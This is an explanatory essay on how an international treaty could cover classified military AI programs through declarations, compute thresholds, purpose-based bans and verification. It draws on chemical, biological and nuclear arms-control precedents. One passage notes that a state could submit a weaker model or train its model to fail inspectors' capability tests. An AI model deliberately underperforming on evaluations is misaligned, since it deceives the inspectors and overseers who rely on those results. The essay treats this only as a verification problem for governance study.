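# How a treaty can cover classified AI programs without full disclosure

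## What a treaty needs to know about secret AI work

A classified AI program is a military or intelligence program to develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) whose details or existence the state keeps secret by law. No treaty currently limits the capability of the AI systems a state may build. If governments negotiate one, they will have to decide what it requires of their own secret programs, which they are unlikely to open fully to a rival. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both exclude national defence. Negotiators of nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional arms treaties had to deal with the same problem, and they devised several ways to bind a military program without exposing all of it.

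Those treaties work through declarations and verification. A declaration is a statement of holdings, sites or activities that a treaty requires a state to make, such as a list of missile bases. Verification is how the other parties check that declarations are true and that everyone keeps the obligations. A state can do some of this without cooperation, using its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, which are then called national technical means. The rest needs consent, because the state being inspected has to let in the inspectors or their instruments.

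### Secret programs on the public record

The best-documented classified AI programs are American. On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) to run its models in classified environments. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the contract. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. OpenAI did not disclose the location, the amount of computing or any specific mission.

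The company also says that the cloud arrangement lets it verify independently that the department stays within the limits. That may reassure Americans, but it gives a foreign government little assurance, because the checkers work for the supplier and hold clearances from the state they are checking.

By May the department had announced agreements of this sort with eight AI firms, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American policy. On 5 June President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the military and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and allowed them to develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Officials had 90 days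 to draw up a computing roadmap, which should include advanced AI facilities with "high security requirements" and a test range for national security uses. A classified annex was due by the same deadline, in early September.

So anyone can read that the United States intends to build secure AI computing sites, but not how many, where, or for which missions. The public learns about other work only through the press. Fudan University cites reports that the NSA kept using Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, while the Pentagon was phasing out the company's products after a dispute over military uses. The White House asserts in the memorandum that America's competitors are also building AI for military and intelligence purposes, but gives no details.

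### What an exemption would leave out

A hypothetical country, State A, has 40 sites with a combined computing capacity of 400,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 AI chip, and the unit is commonly used to add up chips of different makes and generations. Six of the sites are classified, and they hold 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of the total.

Suppose that State A and a rival agree to declare in advance every large training run, and that the treaty exempts classified sites. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model: over weeks or months, thousands of chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Its size is a count of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ of them per second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of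 that in practice. On those assumptions the six classified sites together deliver

$$60{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP per day.}$$

If the treaty's threshold were $10^{26}$ FLOP, the six exempt sites could cross it in about 48 days by working together on one run, and State A would have broken no rule. If they cannot work together, and each holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, a single site would need about 290 days. With a threshold of $10^{28}$ FLOP, the same exemption would look almost harmless, because the six sites together would need some 13 years. Whether an exemption for secret work is tolerable therefore depends on how much computing power it covers and how high the threshold is. The rival state knows the threshold but does not know about the exempt sites' 60,000 H100-equivalents.

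The 60,000 could also grow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, starts from a similar declaration rule between the United States and China. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Secret AI work can't be identified by a distinct kind of machine, the way a missile force can be identified by its silos. State A could exempt a run from the treaty by shipping chips to a classified site or by classifying the site where they already are. An exemption for classified work in effect covers whatever the government decides to classify, and a rival would expect that to include the runs it most wanted to know about.

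### Four separate secrets

A state that calls a program "classified" may want to hide any of four things: that the program exists, where it is, how large it is, and what it does. Governments already disclose some of these and withhold others. When the White House published NSPM-11, it disclosed that it plans secure computing sites but withheld their location and size. OpenAI and the Pentagon disclosed that a program exists and some of the things it may not do.

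A treaty can be just as selective, because different obligations depend on different facts. The table shows what State A would have to reveal about its six classified sites under five possible obligations. "To check" marks a fact that State A need not declare but that the other side would have to learn, from State A or through its own intelligence, to test the declaration.

| Obligation | That the program exists | Where it is | How large it is | What it does |
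|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep total computing capacity under a cap | No | To check | Only within the national total | No |
| Give notice of every training run above a set number of FLOP | No, if notices omit the operator | To check | The size of the run | That a run is under way, but not its purpose |
| Keep all advanced chips at declared sites | Only that the site holds chips | Yes | Yes, site by site | No |
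| Report serious AI incidents | Yes, after an incident | Seldom | No | In part |
| Keep a human involved in every major military action | Yes | To check | No | Yes |

Limits on quantity require fairly little disclosure of secret work. Under a cap, State A declares 400,000 H100-equivalents and need not mention that any of them belong to an intelligence service. Limits on conduct require much more disclosure, since a chip count can't show whether an officer approved a strike. National technical means are also more useful for checking quantity than conduct. Satellites can help locate data centers and roughly estimate their size, because the buildings and their power supplies are visible from above, but the images don't show what the chips inside are computing.

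Disclosing one of the four secrets can also reveal another. If State A declares a total of 400,000 and the rival's analysts can account for 340,000 at the 34 open sites, they can subtract to find the size of the secret part, and they will start looking for the buildings. Closer monitoring reveals more. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, Daley writes, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the wiring between chips, network traffic and details of the training workload. From these it could learn how fast the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work. The monitor can also store the data and analyze it again years later with better tools, so the inspected state has to guess what those tools could reveal.

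Access that shows a state is complying can also show an adversary where to attack it. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The trade-off is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a facility and outside observers cannot tell them apart, as is largely true of data centers. It is still a conjecture that technical methods can separate proof of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn in a contest between major states.

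### How much doubt a government will accept

Some doubt will remain under any of these arrangements, and no instrument can determine how much is acceptable. The standard example is from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a suspicious tremor might require an on-site inspection. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

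In Daley's account, each figure was a political judgment rather than a seismological one, weighing how much uncertainty a government should accept against the opportunities for espionage that every inspection created. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The talks failed, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that called for intrusive inspection.

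State A's rival would face the same gap between measurement and judgment. Suppose the rival's experts conclude that they would find any hidden cluster larger than 20,000 H100-equivalents. They can calculate that, on the assumptions used above, a cluster just under that size needs about 145 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. The rival's leaders would then have to judge whether one undetected run every five months is an acceptable risk. Their answer would depend on what they think such a run could produce, how soon they could respond, and how badly they want State A's runs declared in return.

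Experts are still useful because they can rule out the least plausible claims on either side, but their work can also be used to argue against a treaty. In the test-ban debates, opponents emphasized cavity decoupling, a way of muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The effect was real, but how far a cheat could exploit it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to cheating and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Daley expects the same fight over AI and describes how it could escalate. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. This argument rests on history, since nobody has yet tried such a regime for AI. It is still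 a reason for negotiators to agree early on how much doubt they will tolerate, before each new hypothetical evasion becomes grounds for reopening the text.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced would oblige either to declare any chips, sites or training runs. In February 2026, at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding commitment to 20 principles. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), although the United States was one of the roughly 60 countries that backed a more modest text at the earlier summits. Even the signatories promised to share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security",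 so each can still say nothing about a classified program.

Bilateral talks have gone somewhat further. American and Chinese officials met on AI in May 2024, and later that year their governments agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, formal discussion of AI risks lapsed for two years, until the two governments agreed to resume it during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. In September the two sides discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and a summit in Washington followed within days.

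The Chinese summary of that summit, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in three sentences. The two governments would establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The summary does not define an incident or require either side to report one. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Shortly before the presidents' next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the dialogue a more practical purpose. As The Straits Times'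 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarizes it, the two sides would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which leaves the agreement's scope unclear. A single drone strike is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. The article's only evidence of the agreement is Bessent's remarks, and it quotes no agreed text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side has explained how the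 agreement will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The closest thing to a limit on military AI that the two powers have discussed concerns what a program does, which is what satellites and chip counts are least useful for checking. Outsiders also cannot see all of the written rules. NSPM-11 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as well as the classified annex, and Fudan University's analysts observe that outsiders will struggle to judge how American rules on human oversight are changing when such details are withheld.

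## Prohibitions defined by purpose in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, already limit secret military work according to its purpose. Both use a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans every item in a broad class unless the holder has a permitted purpose for it, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A list of forbidden substances would have been inadequate because some dangerous substances also have peaceful uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which the German army used as a poison gas in 1915, and a vaccine laboratory may have to grow the germ it wants to protect people against. A list would also have missed any poison that a government had invented and kept secret.

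### The wording, clause by clause

Under Article I of the BWC, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can justify a few grams of anthrax for testing a vaccine, but not a few tonnes. The ban covers toxins of any origin, including synthetic ones. The article's second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". That paragraph contains no exception for protective work, which later caused a dispute over American biodefence.

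The CWC defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under Article II.1(a), all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons, except where the holder intends them for purposes the treaty does not prohibit, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A drum of poison is therefore a chemical weapon, even without a munition, if the owner means to use it as one or has far more than the stated purpose needs.

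Article II.2 broadly defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the definition was meant to cover unknown and future chemicals as well as known ones.

Article II.9 of the Chemical Weapons Convention permits peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; law enforcement, including riot control; and some military purposes. A military purpose qualifies only if it has no connection with the use of chemical weapons and does not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare. The U.S. government gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples. Some rocket fuels are very poisonous, but an army may stock them for propulsion. The type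 of chemical must also suit the purpose, so police may not use nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners even though law enforcement is a permitted purpose. The treaty allows police to use tear gas for riot control but bans its use as a method of warfare.

The BWC, unlike the chemical treaty, has no general category of permitted military purposes. The chemical treaty is the more useful model for AI, because armed forces will use AI for much ordinary work that no negotiator would want to ban.

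### How the ban reaches secret and future agents

A government can break the CWC with a substance unknown outside one laboratory. In the last decades of the Cold War, Soviet chemists secretly developed the family of nerve agents now known as Novichok. These agents were not on the treaty's lists of chemicals in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and the parties added them only in 2019. Adding them changed little about the legal ban, because a nerve agent held for use against people was already a chemical weapon. As recently as July 2026, Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over Novichok and over a different chemical that is believed to have killed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

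Classified programs are not exempt either. A party must destroy any chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, or that are in a place under its jurisdiction or control. The U.S. government reads "jurisdiction or control" to include military bases abroad, ships under the state's flag and occupied territory. A state also cannot avoid the ban by having a company do the work, because helping anyone else to do what the treaty forbids is itself a violation. These rules bind a secret laboratory, but the ban itself does not require the state to reveal that the laboratory exists.

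The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals a state must report on and which plants inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses. Chemicals on no schedule get less monitoring, but the ban still applies to them. In practice, the U.S. government expected most states to look mainly at the schedules when deciding what counts as a weapon. This is a weakness because customs officers and factory inspectors work from lists, which won't include a novel agent.

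The treaty partly makes up for this with a quantity rule, since inspectors can measure quantities but not intentions. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes equipment for making any unlisted chemical that can be used as a weapon and has no legitimate use above one tonne a year. The definition exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne and, under certain conditions, plants that make such a chemical only as an unavoidable by-product of up to 3% of their output.

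### Chlorine on an army base

Chlorine shows how the tests work together. It is on no schedule, but it damages the lungs and can kill, so it is a toxic chemical under Article II.2. Suppose that an army base supplies 10,000 people with 150 liters of water each per day and adds 5 milligrams of chlorine per liter. The base uses

$$10{,}000 \times 150 \times 5\ \text{mg} = 7.5\ \text{kg per day},$$

or about 2.7 tonnes a year. Disinfecting water is a permitted purpose. It depends on chlorine being toxic to bacteria, but not on toxicity as a method of warfare. If the base keeps three tonnes in ordinary industrial cylinders, both the type and the quantity fit. If it keeps 300 tonnes, it has enough for 110 years, and the commander needs another explanation. If some of the chlorine is in artillery shells, there is no innocent explanation, and Article II.1(b) separately bans munitions specifically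 designed to do harm by releasing a toxic chemical.

Suppose the base has only its three tonnes of chlorine, and the commander decides to release it upwind of enemy trenches. That intent makes the chlorine a chemical weapon, but an inspector would still count the same number of cylinders. The quantity test can reveal a state that holds far more than its public purpose requires, but not one whose secret purpose requires no more than its public one. The test is even weaker for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample.

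### The Soviet program and American biodefence

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC, was one of its three depositaries, and ran the largest biological weapons program in history while the treaty was in force. The program employed tens of thousands of people. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, an organization set up in the 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

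Other governments learned the program's scale mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw production equipment and test chambers that looked far too large for vaccine research, but their hosts said the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive program in 1992. The purpose-based ban, which had applied throughout, gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for their complaints but had not helped them find the program.

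American biodefence raised a harder legal question, because the government may well have been sincere about its purpose. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times revealed three classified projects. In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, to learn how well it worked. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real agents. In the third project, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine.

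The planned anthrax strain came under the first paragraph of Article I, which allows protective purposes, so the argument was about whether its type and quantity fitted those purposes. The bomblet came under the second paragraph, which has no such exception. Critics, including some officials in the Clinton administration, argued that a copy of a germ bomb is a means of delivery designed for hostile purposes, whatever its builder wants to learn from it. Defenders answered that the CIA had designed its copies for defensive tests, and that they were not complete, usable weapons. The two sides disagree over whether "designed" refers to what a device can do or to why somebody built it. I think a rival state would call the defenders' reading the more dangerous precedent, since any state could build a germ bomb and call it a test article.

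 No court has settled the question. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

### Yearly biodefence declarations

The United States had not mentioned the three projects in its yearly BWC declarations. The parties agreed on these declarations, formally called confidence-building measures, at a conference in 1986, but the treaty text does not require them. Each is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. According to the United Nations' *How to submit*, Form A of the declaration has one part on research centers and laboratories and another on national biodefence programs. A state that fully completes the biodefence part gives the program's aims and funding, and the location, laboratory space and staff numbers of its main sites. That would disclose that a program exists, where it is, how large it is and broadly what it does,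 but not the experimental details.

Participation has grown but is far from complete. Parties submitted 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' daily report on the BWC meetings, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The 2024 figure is about 60% of the membership. Parties had submitted 108 reports for 2025 by 12 September of that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), which put the number of parties at 189.

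Daniel Feakes, who heads the unit, told a meeting in August 2025 that 35 parties had never filed a report, down from 62 in 2020, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). About 65% of that year's reports were open only to other governments. Few officials seem to read them. In a poll of about 60 participants at a workshop for national contact points, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% read them regularly. Feakes told the delegates that the reports were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

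Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also question whether the reports are complete and accurate. South Africa gave grounds for such doubts when it did not use Form F, which covers past offensive and defensive programs, to declare the offensive side of Project Coast, its apartheid-era chemical and biological program. *Biological Weapons Convention* (2014), a paper from the Institute for Security Studies, questions how such forms can build confidence when other states say nothing about an omission like that. A voluntary form for a classified AI program would have the same defect. State A could describe five of its six secret sites, and nobody would have the right to look for the sixth.

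### Inspections for chemicals, talks for biology

The chemical treaty has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects declared sites and can carry out challenge inspections on request, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes. The BWC has no inspectors, and its support unit has four staff positions.

Inspection made a large difference to the chemical weapons that states declared, but less to what they left out. OPCW inspectors finished verifying the destruction of all the declared weapons in 2023. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, and the Novichok attack in England came less than six months later. The biological treaty's record is harder to judge, because nobody can know how many programs would have existed without it. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports,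 credits it with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many people feared. But the Soviet program shows that a determined government could ignore the treaty for years.

BWC members began negotiating a binding verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that the draft's declarations and visits would expose biodefence work and trade secrets without reliably detecting violations. The New York Times published its account of the secret projects six weeks after the rejection.

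In 2022 the parties set up a working group to try again, with verification as one of its seven topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that, after the August 2026 session, the support unit calculated that delegates had accepted 93.5% of the group's draft report, either formally or in informal talks. On verification, however, the draft sets out what a future group would discuss and contains no inspection system. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all parties. A Dutch facilitator then found a compromise by borrowing language from Article I, the purpose-based ban written some fifty years earlier, and delegates accepted almost all the remaining sub-paragraphs.

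None of this is final, because the group works by consensus and any part can fail if the whole report does. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. A review conference will take up the results in 2027. The group's chair has warned that any measure not ready to start then may have to wait for the next review conference, in 2032.

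### An AI clause on the same model

A purpose-based AI ban needs a forbidden purpose as definite as poisoning people in war. One candidate is a cyberattack that disables civilian power, water or health services. Modeled on the two conventions, the clause might read:

An AI treaty could define its prohibitions by purpose, as the chemical and biological weapons treaties do. Each party would undertake never to develop, acquire, keep or run, anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, any AI system able to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems, unless the party intends it for permitted purposes and its capabilities, scale and connections are consistent with those purposes. The same ban would cover any software or equipment designed to use such a system to disable civilian power, water or health services. Permitted purposes would be civilian uses, protection against cyberattack, and military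 or intelligence uses that do not involve disabling those services. A party could keep a system secret, but the prohibitions would still apply to it.

Suppose State A's army runs one general-purpose model at a classified site holding 10,000 H100-equivalents. Officers use it to schedule deliveries of fuel and spare parts and to conduct cyber operations. The model can find software weaknesses, so paragraph 1(a) covers it even when it is planning truck routes. The draft's permitted purposes include logistics, searching the army's own networks for flaws, and breaking into an enemy's air-defence computers, but it forbids shutting down a city's power grid. The same model can do all four, so the clause cannot ban the model without also banning its lawful uses.

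The "types and quantities" test helps less with AI than it did with chlorine. A logistics office does not need a model that can break into computers, but a capable general model may have that skill. A strict reading of the test would therefore forbid the army to use such models for logistics, while a reading that accepted whatever a general model can do would exclude almost nothing. Quantity is not much more useful. Suppose logistics and network defence need 4,000 of the site's 10,000 H100-equivalents. The other 6,000 might look suspicious, but State A can attribute them to some other secret and lawful task. It can also switch the 4,000 to an attack within minutes, and an attack may need only a small share of them.

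The clause works better if it applies to each deployed system, meaning the model and its software tools, instructions and network access. The army could then connect the logistics system to supply databases without giving it attack tools, and set up the cyber system separately with its own permissions and records. Code written to shut down a power station's controls has no use in logistics, so finding it in the logistics system would be strong evidence of a violation.

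Finding the code in the cyber system would restart the argument over Clear Vision. State A would say it wrote the code to test its own power stations. Like its biological counterpart, paragraph 1(b) as drafted has no protective exception, and the word "designed" is just as ambiguous. The chemical treaty offers a better solution. It lets a state make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for protective research, mainly at a single small facility that it must declare, and caps the state's total holdings of these chemicals at one tonne. An AI treaty could allow attack tools for defensive testing at one declared site, disconnected from outside networks.

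Drafters of an AI treaty would also have to be careful about which treaty language they copied. The CWC bans equipment specifically designed for use "directly" with chemical munitions, and the U.S. government takes "directly" to mean "solely". On that reading, the ban does not cover aircraft and artillery that can also deliver ordinary weapons. An AI ban with the same wording would not cover software that can run both a delivery schedule and a cyberattack.

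If the clause is carefully worded, State A's own military lawyers could apply it inside the classified site, where they can read the instructions and the access records. The rival state cannot read either, and it cannot tell from satellite images whether an AI system is routing trucks or attacking a power grid.

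## Limits on capability that apply whatever the use

Negotiators can avoid the question of purpose by setting a capability threshold, which is a measurable level of power or capability above which an obligation applies, whatever the use. Speed limits work the same way, since the police need to know how fast a car was going but not why. Under such a rule, State A's army would have to show that the training run behind its secret model stayed below an agreed number of FLOP, but it would not have to say whether the model plans deliveries or cyberattacks.

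### Nuclear tests and conventional warheads

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Either government could test a design without telling the other which missile or bomber would carry it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the cap as a precedent for AI and says it at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads.

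The test treaty did exempt one use, peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union set off for jobs such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas-well fires. The explosives used for these jobs are hard to tell from weapons, so in 1976 the two governments signed a second treaty that set the same 150-kiloton limit for individual peaceful explosions.

Measuring the explosions proved harder than agreeing on a limit. Seismologists estimate an underground explosion's force from the tremor it causes, but the same explosion causes a stronger tremor in some rock than in others. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that its estimates did not allow enough for the geology of the Soviet test site. The two treaties entered into force only in December 1990, after the governments had agreed to let each other take measurements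 close to the larger explosions.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until February 2026, applied a similar idea to missiles. Each side could deploy 1,550 warheads. Every reentry vehicle (the part of a missile that carries a weapon back down through the atmosphere) on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, even if it held a conventional explosive. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that "warhead" was only a unit of account. If the United States had put ten conventional reentry vehicles on its missiles, it could have deployed ten fewer nuclear ones, and Russian inspectors would not have needed to find out which were which.

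Decoys, ballast and other non-nuclear objects were exempt from the count if they were on a missile that the owner had declared to carry at least one nuclear weapon, but the owner had to let inspectors check them with radiation detectors. Each bomber counted as one warhead because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on board, and a literal count would have been zero.

An AI treaty could count chips in the same way, by treating every chip at a classified site as available for training. State A could then use its 60,000 secret H100-equivalents for codebreaking or weather forecasting without disclosing the use, but the chips would still count against its allowance.

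### The numbers in a draft AI agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement to show how governments could stop the development of artificial superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft bans any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP and any post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Post-training normally means further training after a model's main run, but here it also includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Any permitted run above $10^{22}$ FLOP must be reported in advance, approved and monitored, while smaller runs face no requirements.

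Separately, any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the state has declared and opened to monitoring. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, share a fast network or work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

The hardware limit supports the training limits by making a forbidden run very slow on unmonitored chips. With the 40% utilization assumed earlier, State A's six classified sites, working together, would reach the ban in

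$$\frac{10^{24}}{60{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 42{,}000 \text{ seconds, or about 12 hours.}$$

A cluster of 16 would need about five years.

| Limit | What the draft requires | 60,000 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring above this | 7 minutes | 18 days |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | No post-training above this | 70 minutes | 6 months |
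| $10^{24}$ FLOP | No training above this | 12 hours | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate two years rather than five for the last figure because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format in which an H100 works twice as fast. On those assumptions, State A's secret sites would need less than five hours. A rival that learned of a violation the next morning would be too late to prevent it, so this limit depends on continuous monitoring of large sites.

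Other proposals set the ban higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose limits on training range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. State A's classified sites would need about 16 months to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP. Two of the proposals also cap processing speed, at $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. If the lower cap applied per site, six sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would fall just below it. Inspectors could check that cap by counting chips, without following any particular training run.

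The MIRI draft's limit is low even by the standards of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded $10^{24}$ by the middle of that year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets states keep and run their old models. A secret model that State A trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP before the agreement would remain legal, but State A could not train it much further.

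### Military computing and exceptions

The draft has no military exemption. Under Article IV, each government promises to stay below the training limits itself and to hold everyone in its jurisdiction to them. Article V requires each government to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit within 120 days, giving the location, the number and type of chips, and the connections between them. State A would have to register all six of its classified sites.

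Article VII allows lighter monitoring at sites sensitive for national security. For example, foreign inspectors might have less physical access, and automated equipment might do more of the monitoring. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but still think it necessary to verify that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites. They also warn that other states may find the different treatment unfair. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance at a site, the draft requires the owner to switch off the AI hardware.

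The draft's rules for training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would reveal the most about a secret program. Before such a run, a state must show inspectors all its training code and data. The inspectors work under supervision and may not take data away, and the commentary lists classified data among the things these rules should protect. But an inspector who reads training data full of radar signals or intercepted messages will know roughly what the model is for. State A could avoid this only by keeping its secret runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP, a limit its six sites would reach in seven minutes, or by running old models instead of training new ones.

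Exceptions also make the purpose of a run matter again. A technical body created by the agreement may allow otherwise banned runs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its director-general considers safe. The United States and China, as the first members of the governing council, can each veto the council's decisions. Defence is not on the list, but a military project could qualify if the director-general considered it safe. State A would have to explain what the project was to get permission.

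### Testing the model instead

A treaty could instead limit what a model can do. It might ban any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, however little computing it took to train. This would be closer to what governments worry about, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer it. They chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A state can, however, estimate the size of a training run in advance.

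By then it may be too late to undo the result. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, later defended it in *The Closing Window* (2026). The paper points out that training normally leaves many copies of a model on different chips. Even the largest openly available models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. No known method can prove to another government that every copy is gone. Barnett also argues that existing tests often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to choose a score as a legal limit.

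Secrecy is a bigger problem in testing classified models than commercial ones, because inspectors would need access to the model and their results could be more sensitive than its code. If State A's model failed a test of attacks on air-defence networks, the rival would learn that its own networks were safe from that model, and if the model passed, the rival would know what to repair. State A would also have a reason to submit a weaker model or train the real one to fail, and inspectors would need a way to verify that the model they tested was the one in use.

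Measuring compute reveals less about a program, but it indicates danger only indirectly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways to improve a model without a large training run. An operator can give the model more time to work on each problem. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), or adapt an existing model to a new task, typically with less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. The draft has a separate limit on post-training that covers some of these methods, but its definition of training excludes those that leave the model's internal numbers unchanged, such as better instructions or more time to work.

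The draft uses capability tests as a supplement. The technical body may test models from monitored runs and lower the limits if those models prove too capable. Other governments would not get access to a model they had not trained, but the technical body could demand a copy. A military laboratory might object to that almost as strongly as to giving other governments access.

### How quickly a fixed limit loses its force

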